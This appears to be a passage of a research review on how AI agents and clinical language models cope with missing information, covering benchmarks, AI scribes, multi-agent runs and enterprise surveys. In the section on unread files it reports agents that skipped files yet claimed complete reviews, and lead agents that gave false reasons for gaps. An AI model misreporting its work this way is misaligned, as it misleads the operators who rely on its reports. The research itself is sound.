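A hospital could avoid that bias by having the agent ask about a random sample of routine orders, including those that look complete. This would be slow. If, as assumed earlier, 2% of patients have an unrecorded bleed and asking reveals it 60% of the time, staff would have to answer about 4,200 questions to produce 50 examples of a hidden bleed.

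## Tests of clinical language models on incomplete cases

Training an agent to notice gaps is hard because somebody usually has to know beforehand what is missing. A clinical score avoids this problem. It is a short checklist that turns findings about a patient into points, and doctors compare the total with a threshold. Anyone can compare a case description with the checklist to see which facts are missing and whether they could change the result.

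### When a missing fact cannot change the answer

CHADS2 is a score for the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of two or more means high risk. The table shows three descriptions of a 65-year-old man with atrial fibrillation:

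| What the description contains | Lowest possible total | Highest possible total | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier stroke and high blood pressure, no diabetes or heart failure | 3 | 3 | High risk |
| Earlier stroke, nothing about the other three conditions | 2 | 5 | High risk |
| Nothing about any of the four conditions | 0 | 5 | Unable to determine |

The second description lacks three facts, but none of them matters because the stroke alone reaches the threshold. In general, a patient meets the threshold for certain when the lowest possible total is at least the threshold, and misses it for certain when the highest possible total is below it. Otherwise, the missing facts could change the answer. The same calculation helps an agent choose what to ask. For the third description, the agent should ask about a stroke first, because a stroke alone would reach the threshold, while the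 patient would need two of the other three conditions to reach it.

Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, used 16 such scores to write 94 cases of these three kinds. Eight models first had to explain each score, and the researchers tested a model only on the scores it explained correctly, so ignorance of the rules cannot account for the errors. The models then answered "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine". These are the shares of right answers for all eight models together, worked out from the published figures:

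| Instruction | Nothing missing | Missing facts cannot change the answer | Missing facts could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the answer | 98% | 89% | 44% |
| Think step by step first | 99% | 90% | 55% |
| Think first, and choose "Unable to determine" if unsure | 99% | 86% | 64% |

The last instruction told the model that the user would go to prison if the model made mistakes. Even so, the models gave a definite answer in about a third of the cases that had no definite answer.

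Watanabe and colleagues conclude that a model can avoid premature answers only by refusing more often when it could have answered. This trade-off is a tendency among these models, but Gemini 3 Pro is an exception. Compared with step-by-step thinking alone, the stern instruction raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 73% to 86% when the missing facts mattered and lowered it from 81% to 62% when they did not. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 43% to 67% when the missing facts mattered, and it answered every case correctly when they did not, whatever the instruction.

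### Filling in a plausible value

The models made 125 errors when they reasoned step by step. In 102 of them (81.6%), the model assumed a plausible value for a missing item and drew a firm conclusion from it. In another 18, it treated the missing item as a reason not to decide or, to be safe, assumed the worse outcome.

Gemini 3 Pro made the more common error, answering without enough information, on a severity score for acute pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas). The score has eight items, and three points mean a severe case. The description covered four items, all worth no points, and left out four blood values, so the total could be anything from 0 to 4. Gemini listed the missing values, reasoned that three of them were unlikely to be abnormal, and answered that the case was not severe. GPT-5.2 made the opposite error on the Apgar score for newborns, where seven points or more is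 normal. The four signs in the description already added up to seven, but the model declined to answer because the fifth, muscle tone, was missing.

Gemini's reasoning had some basis, since three abnormal values out of four may well be unlikely, and the benchmark ignores how likely each value is. But Gemini had identified the gap, and a hospital can usually measure all four values from one blood sample, so asking would have taken little extra work. In most errors of this kind, the models treated a finding that the description did not mention as absent, which is the closed-world reading of a record.

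Asking a model to check its own work did not help. When o3-pro reviewed its quick answers to the 32 cases where the missing facts mattered, it approved all of them, although only 11 were right.

The researchers assumed that doctors would score 100% and did not test any. The models are also about a year old. A more lasting limitation is that a clinical score lists what the model should look for, while the agent in the blood thinner example has no such list to prompt it to look for a bleed. Where a checklist exists, ordinary software can calculate the lowest and highest possible totals without error, and an agent could call that software instead of reasoning about plausible values.

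### Adding a third option

A model that recognises it cannot decide must still choose whether to ask a question or hand the case to a clinician. Yang and Wu gave three models that choice, using 50 synthetic patients from a public data set. They made four versions of each patient's case, showing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the facts, for a total of 200 cases. The models did not know how much was hidden. A model that chose to ask could request one fact from a list of those hidden, and then had to make a diagnosis or defer to a clinician.

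| Model | Decided at once | Asked | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 cases, and in 37 of the 50 cases where they had all the facts. Some of this disagreement may come from the settings, because GPT ran with its reasoning switched off. Still, if a hospital replaced one model with another, its agent could send clinicians many times as many cases as before, even with the same charts and instructions.

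Asking questions made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis but did not clearly improve its decisions. When Qwen received an answer to its own question, it made a diagnosis 68% of the time, and 65% of those diagnoses were right. When Yang and Wu instead revealed a randomly chosen fact, it made a diagnosis 57% of the time, and 67% of those were right. In the 81 cases where the two facts differed, the fact Qwen asked for led to a better outcome than the random one 16 times and a worse outcome 16 times.

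Yang and Wu also ran Qwen on the same cases with only two options, to decide or to abstain:

| Outcome in 200 cases | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

The third option rescued 14 of Qwen's 32 wrong diagnoses, mostly or partly by passing the case to a clinician, which counted as a rescue whether or not it was necessary. But Qwen also lost 43 of its 105 right diagnoses. The number of wrong diagnoses fell only from 32 to 30, because at least 12 of the 30 were new errors in cases that Qwen had previously got right or left alone. Clinicians would have had 29 more cases to resolve, and the small drop in wrong diagnoses could easily be chance.

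The count of undecided cases includes 25 in which Qwen asked for more information when the data set contained no more. This was not necessarily a mistake, since a real patient could always answer another question. The data set also does not label the best action in each case, so the experiment cannot show which of the three models chose best. It does show that adding an "ask" option is not enough to give a model good judgement about when to use it.

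### Telling a model what a blank means

Filling in a normal value for a missing result was an error on the clinical scores, but it can be sensible when doctors skip tests they consider unnecessary. Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether language models use such informative gaps. They gave models the laboratory results of 500 coronary care unit patients from their first 48 hours in hospital and asked for each patient's risk of dying there.

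They scored the estimates by log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If a patient dies after the model put the risk at 80%, the loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If the model had put it at 10%, the loss would be 2.30. A model that always answered 50% would score 0.69, and lower is better. The researchers tried four ways of presenting the missing tests to Qwen3 models of different sizes:

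| Model size (parameters) | Missing tests left out | Labelled "Not measured" | Told to work out what the gaps mean | Told that an omitted test can mean a stable patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1.07 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 8 billion | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 14 billion | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 32 billion | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

Labelling the blanks made almost no difference. In AbsenceBench, placeholders helped models find deleted text, but here the models also had to know what a blank implied. Telling them to work that out made the two larger models perform worse, and only the explicit explanation helped models of every size.

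Adding 50 example patients with known outcomes helped the smallest model a great deal, but when combined with the explicit explanation, it raised the 14-billion-parameter model's loss from 0.43 to 0.52. The models began to give too high a probability of death to patients who looked very ill, some of whom survived.

These are small open models, and larger ones may know more about why doctors order tests. But the useful instruction described how the record's gaps arose, which a model cannot learn from the record itself. The same instruction would mislead a model reading the North Carolina problem lists, so an operator needs to know how staff keep a particular record before writing such an instruction.

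### Looking up what could be missing

Another approach uses medical knowledge to suggest what to ask. Dang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KnowGuard*, built a system that consults published guidelines before it decides whether it knows enough. They call this "investigate before abstain", although abstaining here means asking the patient another question. The system works in rounds:

1. The model starts with the patient's age, sex and main complaint.
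2. It searches a network of about 22,000 medical terms and more than 100,000 links between them, taken from over 300 World Health Organization guidelines. It looks for facts related to what the patient has said and follows links from facts it found earlier.
3. It ranks these facts by their relevance to the latest answer, their connection to earlier findings, and whether they concern patients of this kind. Older findings gradually lose weight.
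4. With the top facts in view, it either makes a diagnosis or asks a question, and each answer starts a new round.

In one case of abdominal pain, the network linked a class of HIV drugs to acute pancreatitis, and the system reached that diagnosis. A model that only rated its own confidence would have had nothing in particular directing it to the drugs.

Over three sets of cases, KnowGuard was right 73% of the time on average after 5.7 rounds of questions and answers. The most accurate alternative, in which the model simply judged whether it was ready to decide, was right 69% of the time after 13.0 rounds. When the model was given whole documents to read, it stopped after about one to three rounds and was right in fewer than 60% of cases. Removing KnowGuard's ranking step also made it stop early. As with Qwen, more information seems to have made the model more likely to answer, whether or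 not it was the right information.

All these results come from GPT-4, an old model, and from simulated patients who knew every fact and answered truthfully. Guidelines also contain only general knowledge. An agent could learn from them to ask about bleeding before it restarts a blood thinner, but it could not learn a reason specific to one ward or patient.

### Patients who leave things out

Many people now describe their symptoms to a chatbot before they see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of advice on how urgently patients need care, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. In these cases the patient, rather than an operator, decides what information the model receives.

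*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they normally would, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. Each group produced 600 responses.

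When the models received the full scenario, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, respectively. They were no better than the comparison group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming a condition.

In the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about 69% of the time, down from 95%, which suggests that they lacked information they needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant seems to have withheld facts on purpose to test the model's suggestions.

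But the larger loss came afterwards, when about half of the correct suggestions were left out of the participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and participants were poor at picking the right ones. Better questions would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

The participants left facts out even though they had the whole scenario in front of them. People with real symptoms might forget more, or might take more care because their own health was at stake. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that newer ones may do better.

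The team also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results for each scenario did not predict those of real people. Tang and colleagues found a similar problem with simulated operators. This problem is also a reason to be cautious about KnowGuard's results.

Researchers have since begun to test models on conversations with less clear openings. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses four conversations that begin with incomplete, misspelled and harmless-sounding messages and reveal the danger only later. In *ELICITED* (2026), models question simulated patients based on real hospital records. Most of their questions concern the main complaint, its symptoms and pain, so the models, like clinicians receiving handoffs, mostly ask about what the other person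 has already raised. For a vague first message, *CARE-Bench* suggests asking a few targeted questions and giving brief safety advice, so that someone who never replies at least knows when to seek help.

### Models that write the record

Hospitals also use language models to write notes, which become the records that the next clinician or agent reads. In an early study at a New York hospital, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), Hartman, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write the note that accompanies a patient from the emergency department to a ward. Three emergency doctors then rated the model's notes and the original doctors' notes for 50 patients.

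The doctors' notes were slightly more complete on average, at 4.16 out of 5 compared with 4.00. The difference was larger for dangerous omissions. In 13 of 150 ratings, a reviewer judged that the model's omissions could cause a serious safety event, one level below a threat to life. No reviewer gave a doctor's note such a rating. The reviewers assumed the worst case, in which nobody edits the note. The model's notes nevertheless scored higher on automatic measures, which mostly measure overlap with a reference text. The research team had edited the reference notes and had trained the model on notes of the same kind.

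*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on summarising the doctor's notes for 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Reviewers found that 47% of the summaries omitted something relevant, most often from the physical examination. They judged most errors fairly harmless, but two omissions could have led to permanent harm. One summary left out a stroke alert that staff had raised, and the other left out an eye pressure measurement.

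One omission closely resembles the invented blood thinner case. GPT-4's summary left out that a nurse had seen bleeding and that someone had applied a pressure dressing, both of which were in the original note. An agent that read only the summary would have found no sign of a bleed.

GPT-4 also filled gaps with plausible guesses, as the models did on the clinical scores. The hospital had removed some words from the notes to protect patients' privacy, and in 15 instances the model invented replacements. In the most dangerous case, it wrote that a patient's vertigo was probably due to a stroke, when the actual diagnosis was migraine.

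Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, report fewer omissions from a model they trained for one hospital in Seoul. Six of its 50 draft discharge notes left something out. Six doctors had also written notes by hand for the same patients. Of their 36 notes for the patients with faulty drafts, 21 (58%) left out the same item as the model.

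The researchers take this as a sign that the omitted items were unimportant. That may be right, but doctors also leave out things that matter, as the interns in Chicago did. If people and models tend to omit the same facts, comparing a model's note with a doctor's will miss many of the gaps.

The doctors in Seoul then edited the drafts, which took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 69.5 seconds for writing notes by hand. The edited notes were closer in wording to the model's drafts than to the notes the same doctors had written by hand. All but the least experienced of the six doctors removed a treatment the model had invented. Song and colleagues did not report whether the doctors restored missing items, which are harder to spot than invented ones.

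### Automated note-takers

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note. *One note in three* (2026) compares three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. Of their 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one confirmed failure. The largest group of failures involved missing or wrong allergies and medicines. In one consultation, the doctor asked about allergies, the patient answered, and the doctor prescribed a drug, but the note contained nothing about allergies. In another, the doctor told the patient that they probably had gastroenteritis, but the note contained no diagnosis.

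The examples come from staged or specially written consultations, so the rate in ordinary clinics may differ. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, reports that two of the three products also recorded physical examinations in their notes of some telephone consultations, where no such examination is possible. The notes presented the patient's statements as the doctor's observations.

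A camera may prevent some omissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that could also see the patient's medicines during simulated interviews. The scribe left out 10 of 2,160 pieces of information and recorded 36 wrongly. One of the 36 was a prawn allergy, which it entered as "no known allergies".

A second model checking the notes is unlikely to catch most omissions. In addition to the weakness with clinical notes described earlier, *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) found that models could barely tell complete from incomplete answers to patients' medical questions. They scored between 0.49 and 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read more than 90% of all answers. Even when a model and a clinician both judged an answer incomplete, they sometimes identified different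 omissions.

### How an omission passes from one system to the next

Suppose that in the blood thinner example the night nurse did write down the bleed. A model then summarises the nursing notes for the morning team and leaves out the bleed, the kind of omission GPT-4 made in the San Francisco test. The agent that restarts the drug reads this summary, which gives no sign that a recorded fact is missing.

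The loss can get worse at the next step. If another model uses the summary to fill in a form with a field for complications, it may enter "none", just as the scribe entered "no known allergies" for the patient who was allergic to prawns. This turns the gap into a false entry, and an agent looking for evidence about bleeding will find a clear statement that there was none.

In this version, the fact is still in the nursing notes, so an agent can recover it without asking anyone if it reads those notes before taking an action that is hard to undo. Links from each statement in the summary to its source, and a list of the notes covered, can help. A scribe works from a conversation, so unless the clinic keeps the recording, only the doctor and the patient might remember an answer that the scribe left out.

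The doctor who signs the note is the best person to catch an omission, because they were in the room and still remember the visit clearly. A scribe could make this easier by listing standard topics such as allergies, current medicines and recent bleeding, and marking each as "discussed", "denied by the patient" or "not discussed". A doctor who had just asked about allergies would probably notice "not discussed" beside that topic. If the label were correct, a later agent could use it to identify what it still had to ask.

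## Recorded agent runs, usage data and company surveys

When an agent is missing a fact, a colleague or another agent may have it in a file. Researchers can use logs of agents' work to check whether they try to get it, comparing what an agent claimed with what it opened, counted or asked. Surveys of managers and usage data from AI companies cover far more real work, but in much less detail.

### Documents that another agent held

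*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 recorded runs in which each agent had private documents and tools. The Salesforce-led team wrote 488 scenarios, from legal drafting to price negotiations, and ran them with Claude, GPT and Grok models. The agents could not open one another's files, but could look up other agents in a directory and message them.

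In the legal scenarios, a lead agent had to write a document while other agents held some of the sources. The researchers varied whether the task named those sources. Lead agents tended to contact the other agents when it did, but often contacted nobody when it didn't. In one run, the lead knew of four specialists and decided that they had "no role in this deliverable". In 46 runs, leads using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sent no messages and never mentioned the other agents.

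In two runs led by GPT models, the lead agent noticed that documents were missing. In one, it had to draft a fee letter for a loan. Its folder held two documents, which referred to a commitment letter and several other papers that weren't there. The agent drafted the fee letter from the two it had and wrote that the rest "were not available for review". It also warned that the commitment letter might already contain one of the terms. Another agent had the commitment letter, but the lead agent never contacted it.

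In the other run, the agent had to write a briefing paper on an antitrust case. The assignment mentioned eight attached documents, but the folder held only four. The agent wrote to a colleague, listed the four it had, and asked whether the colleague had the others or knew their file names. Its instructions had not included who held the missing documents.

Both agents noticed the gap, so better detection would not have helped with the fee letter. The agent writing it treated its folder as the limit of what it could find out. The finished documents scored almost the same, 0.74 for the fee letter and 0.77 for the briefing paper. The tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but Shekkizhar and colleagues found that such scores depended mainly on the lead agent and did not reflect its failure to consult the others. An operator who judges agents by the finished document may therefore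 never learn which agents ask questions.

Some of the finished documents also gave a false reason for the gap. One lead listed an expert's report and a file of sales data as "not reviewed because not provided", but two agents it had not contacted had them. Another took every legal standard in a zoning memo from a second-hand account, although the only other agent in the scenario had the text of the ordinance. A lawyer who reads "not provided" may conclude that the client never sent the file. If the lead had written "not in my folder, and I have not asked the other agents", it would have been accurate and the lawyer would have known what to do next.

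Asking did not always solve the problem. Lead agents often finished their work before a colleague replied, more often in larger teams. Colleagues could also be wrong about what they could find. In one scenario, an agent needed the result of the 2026 World Cup final, and only one colleague could reach the web. After its browsing tool failed twice, that colleague replied that it had no access. In another run, the colleague with web access used a simple command instead and found the score.

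A second check might have exposed the false reply, but Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents did sometimes redo calculations. An agent that noticed a contradiction might still not act on it. A shopping agent that wanted eight tents pointed out that the merchant's claim of a shortage conflicted with the shop's own shipping board. The merchant's agent continued to claim a shortage, and the shopping agent gave up, although the warehouse had 40 tents.

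The scenarios were staged, and the researchers relied partly on AI agents to sort the logs, so they may have missed some failures. They also ran each model only in products that suit it, which makes it hard to separate the model's effect from that of the software around it. They therefore claim only that these failures occur and do not estimate how often.

### Files that agents left unread

Agents can also create gaps in material they already have. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a team's backlog or the code of a payments service. The models could read all the files in each task at once. A program checked the logs and counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

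| What the agent did | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Read at least part of every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Skipped files and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 622 (80.4%) would have misled the reader. The prompts asked the agents to report how they scoped the review, so they had a clear opportunity to disclose what they skipped. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read part of every file.

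A language model judged whether each report disclosed the gap, but the list of unread files came directly from the log. An operator could generate the same list automatically and attach it to the agent's report. The list would show which files the agent's "nothing found" covers, though it would not reveal a fact that was missing from every file.

### How a partial result becomes a wrong count

A tool can create a similar gap even when the agent skips nothing. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to know how many bank accounts were reachable from a particular account in March. The right answer is 343, but the tool returns only the first page of 100 rows. If the tool doesn't indicate that there are more, an agent that counts the rows will report 100. The query ran without an error, and 100 is a plausible number.

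Any further count on the same page has the same problem. Suppose that 12 of the 100 rows also meet a second condition, such as a recent change of owner. The other 243 accounts could all meet it, or none of them could. If an agent finds k matches among r delivered rows and the full result has n rows, then

k ≤ true count ≤ k + (n − r)

which here gives a range from 12 to 12 + (343 − 100) = 255. The table shows what the agent can safely claim, depending on what the tool reports:

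| Question | Tool reports only the rows | Tool also reports a total of 343 |
|---|---|---|
| How many accounts were reachable? | At least 100 | Exactly 343 |
| How many of them changed owner? | At least 12 | Between 12 and 255 |
| Were any in Ohio, if none on the page were? | Unknown | Unknown |

The estimate that 12% of the 343 accounts, or about 41, changed owner is valid only if the page is a random sample. It may not be, because many databases return rows in some order, such as newest first.

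Information is often lost before it reaches the agent. Singh and colleagues audited ToolUniverse, a system that connects agents to scientific databases, and confirmed 91 failures. They traced 52 to the databases' programming interfaces, which other software uses to query them, and 25 to the code that links those interfaces to the agent. Missing data or fields were the most common problem. For example, one database of metabolic models shows on its website which organism a model describes, but its programming interface returned a blank.

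The agent in the audit generally told the user about failures that produced an error, such as a refused login, but often failed to mention that a result might be cut short. Singh and colleagues used a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. A stronger model might more often recognize that a round number of rows may be only the first page, but no model can recover a total that the interface doesn't send.

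### Results that report their own completeness

Zhang proposes attaching metadata to every result, including whether the result is complete, how many rows exist in total, and which version of the data the system read. This extends the completeness statements of database theory to the results agents receive. The metadata would stay with the data through later steps, so a count made from a partial page would be given as a range.

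Because the agent can ignore the reported total, Zhang adds a check before the answer is released. A program compares each number in the answer with the description of the result behind it. It would reject "100 accounts" and accept "343 accounts". If someone later corrects the March data, the system would mark the saved answer as possibly out of date before anyone reuses it in a fraud report.

The paper is a research agenda, and Zhang reports no test of the complete design. Computing an exact total for a check can take as long as running the original query, and a strict check will sometimes hold back a correct answer. Zhang acknowledges that the method can certify only what the database contains, so it would not reveal a bleed that nobody had recorded.

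### Results that agents lose along the way

On long tasks, agents also lose information they once had. Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, describe a coding agent that saw a shortened view of a file, which left out a line that needed changing. The agent edited the file anyway, and its next test failed.

Researchers tested whether lost information causes agents to make errors. They gave four models tasks in which the agent had to store values and recall them later, while the software removed older values from view. When a value the agent needed was gone, it answered correctly 11.3% of the time on average. It was right every time when the researchers put the value back, and never right when they added an irrelevant value of the same length instead. The errors were therefore caused by the missing value, not by the amount of text.

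The agents kept working after the loss. In one 64-step calculation, 19 steps went wrong because an input was missing, and another 26 because they used earlier wrong results. The agent's arithmetic was correct throughout, so checking any one of those 26 steps alone would not have revealed the error.

Mehrotra and colleagues also work out the least an agent has to remember. If its possible histories lead to N different sets of later answers, it needs to keep log₂ N bits. In their example, an agent has searched a program for a bug and now needs to know only which file to edit and which of two date formats to use. Six possible histories lead to four different sets of answers, so the agent needs log₂ 4 = 2 bits and can forget everything else about its search.

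An agent often doesn't know which details later steps will need. In one test, an agent scored 0.41 when its memory kept the most recently used results and 0.93 when it kept exactly the right ones. More storage would not have closed this gap, because the memory already had room for all 16 results the agent might need.

These tests use artificial tasks. In 3,592 runs on real software, tasks that required more memory failed more often, but the link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for task length and difficulty. The tests show that lost results can cause failures, but it remains unclear how many failures in real work they cause.

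### How often deployed agents ask

The largest published figures on asking come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). In 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude also sorted the reasons for a sample of pauses and interruptions. These were the most common:

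| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
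| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Most of Claude's reasons for stopping concern something it could see, such as a vague request or a locked system. None concerns whether a file that looks complete is missing something. People most often interrupted Claude to provide context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. That category includes both facts Claude had never received and mistakes it could have avoided, so missing context alone probably accounts for a smaller share.

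Users can interrupt Claude only if they are watching it work. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, even though experienced users more often let Claude act without approving each step. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. It acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that the product's design affects when Claude asks.

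*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs, with data up to September 2026. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. In another 45.7% of turns, they pushed back after the agent had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification.

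This is compatible with Anthropic's finding, because an agent can ask rarely and still ask more often than people interrupt. The high rate of pushback suggests people mostly correct agents after seeing a result, as the Ask2Decide operators did when they rejected unworkable plans. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit at that point. However, a language model did the sorting, and Baumann and colleagues did not separate corrections that supplied a missing fact from the rest. Programmers who publish their logs may also behave differently from other users.

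Some newer models also rarely ask clarifying questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked, 24% were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

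Some of the answers made the agent's results worse. In one task, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and the agent failed each time, though it had succeeded with the original request when it didn't ask. The simulated users had invented an answer they had no information to support, and a person who feels obliged to answer might do the same. An agent could reduce this risk by looking at the site first and asking whether 2024 would do.

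Usage data cannot show how often an agent should have asked a question. In a log of real work, a task where the agent missed a gap looks the same as a task with nothing missing, unless somebody complains. In a benchmark, researchers can identify the missed gaps because they know which ones were planted.

### What people add when they step in

If agents often fail because they lack facts that their users know, better-informed users should get better results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found this pattern in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. Novices achieved success that the log could confirm, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. These figures are adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value and the user's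 broad occupation.

One of Anthropic's examples of an expert is an accountant who cannot program but tells Claude exactly which rules a script must follow, and notices when the script mishandles a rare case at the end of the month. The accountant's advantage comes partly from supplying facts and partly from recognising a wrong result, and the ratings do not separate the two. Claude also judged expertise partly by how precisely people phrased their instructions and who corrected whom, so users may have looked more expert when their sessions went smoothly.

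*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) offers a counterexample from a single project, in which a person sent 162 messages while working with coding agents to speed up GPU programs. Every large improvement followed a question that either directed the agent to another part of the system or challenged its claim that it had reached a limit, and none followed a message that gave the agent information it lacked. The agents asked 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to stop or accept the current state.

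The agents could measure a program's speed themselves, so they could find most of what they needed once they had a reason to look. The fee letter agent similarly needed prompting to contact a colleague, and the question "Have you asked the others?" would have been enough.

### Where "95% of pilots fail" comes from

Vendors and analysts often argue that AI projects fail because staff hold knowledge that the system never receives. They can cite a widely repeated figure that 95% of company AI pilots fail. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by Project NANDA, an MIT group that builds infrastructure for AI agents. The researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

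The report uses the 95% figure in several senses. Its summary states that 95% of organisations get no return from generative AI, and then that 5% of pilots are "extracting millions in value". The chart behind the failure rate covers tools built for a specific task, which 60% of organisations had investigated, 20% had piloted and 5% had successfully implemented. The 95% includes organisations that never tried such a tool. If all three shares refer to the same organisations, a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded, so the failure rate for pilots is 75%. For general chatbots, the same chart shows that 50% had piloted them and 40% had implemented them.

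The report also defines success in two ways. A note under the chart counts a tool as successful if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The appendix requires use beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets, and describes measuring returns six months after the pilot. A tool that saved staff an hour a day could fail the first test if nobody mentioned the saving, or the second if nobody set a target. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that definitions varied between organisations, that their sample may be unrepresentative, and that six months may be too short. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations they interviewed, it represents two or three of them.

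Press coverage changed the details further. Fortune (2025) reported that about 5% of pilots achieve rapid revenue growth, a narrower test than either of the report's definitions. It also described the research as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, numbers that do not match the report's.

The report gives only limited support to the idea that missing context explains why pilots stalled. The interviewers asked executives how many pilots they had launched since January 2024, how many were now in use at scale, and what had stalled the others. In a separate rating of five barriers, which did not include missing context, unwillingness to adopt new tools ranked first and concerns about output quality second.

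Users said they did not trust AI with critical work because the tools did not learn from feedback and needed too much context from them each time. These users knew what the tools lacked and were tired of typing it in again. A tool with a better memory would help them, but it would not obtain facts that nobody had mentioned. Most of the report also concerns chatbots and document tools rather than agents that act on their own.

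Project NANDA also had a stake in the diagnosis. The report attributes failures to tools that cannot remember and adapt, and lists NANDA's own framework among the ones that will help companies overcome the problem.

### What the 68% figure measures

Renascence's *Enterprises with AI context layers report agent failures* (2026), a repost of an article by the technology news site VentureBeat, describes a July 2026 survey of 101 companies with more than 100 employees. In the previous six months, 68% had traced a confident but wrong answer from an AI agent to missing or inconsistent business context, and 37% had done so more than once.

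The percentage counts companies with at least one wrong answer in six months, so it doesn't distinguish a company whose agents failed once from one whose agents failed every day. It also doesn't show how many wrong answers had other causes.

"Missing or inconsistent" covers several problems. Two departments may define revenue differently, a search may fail to return the right document, or an employee may know something that nobody wrote down. Vendors and analysts describe only the last of these. An article on the June survey, *57% of enterprises have watched AI agents be confidently wrong*, gives an outdated definition and an unretrieved document as examples, and in both cases somebody had written the information down.

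That survey found a rate of 57%, also among 101 companies. With samples this small, the increase of 11 points in a month could easily be chance. The two six-month periods also overlap by about five months. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*, a note on its June surveys, states that the samples are self-selected and that readers should treat some findings as showing only a rough direction. VentureBeat also runs a conference tied to this research, so it benefits from interest in the subject.

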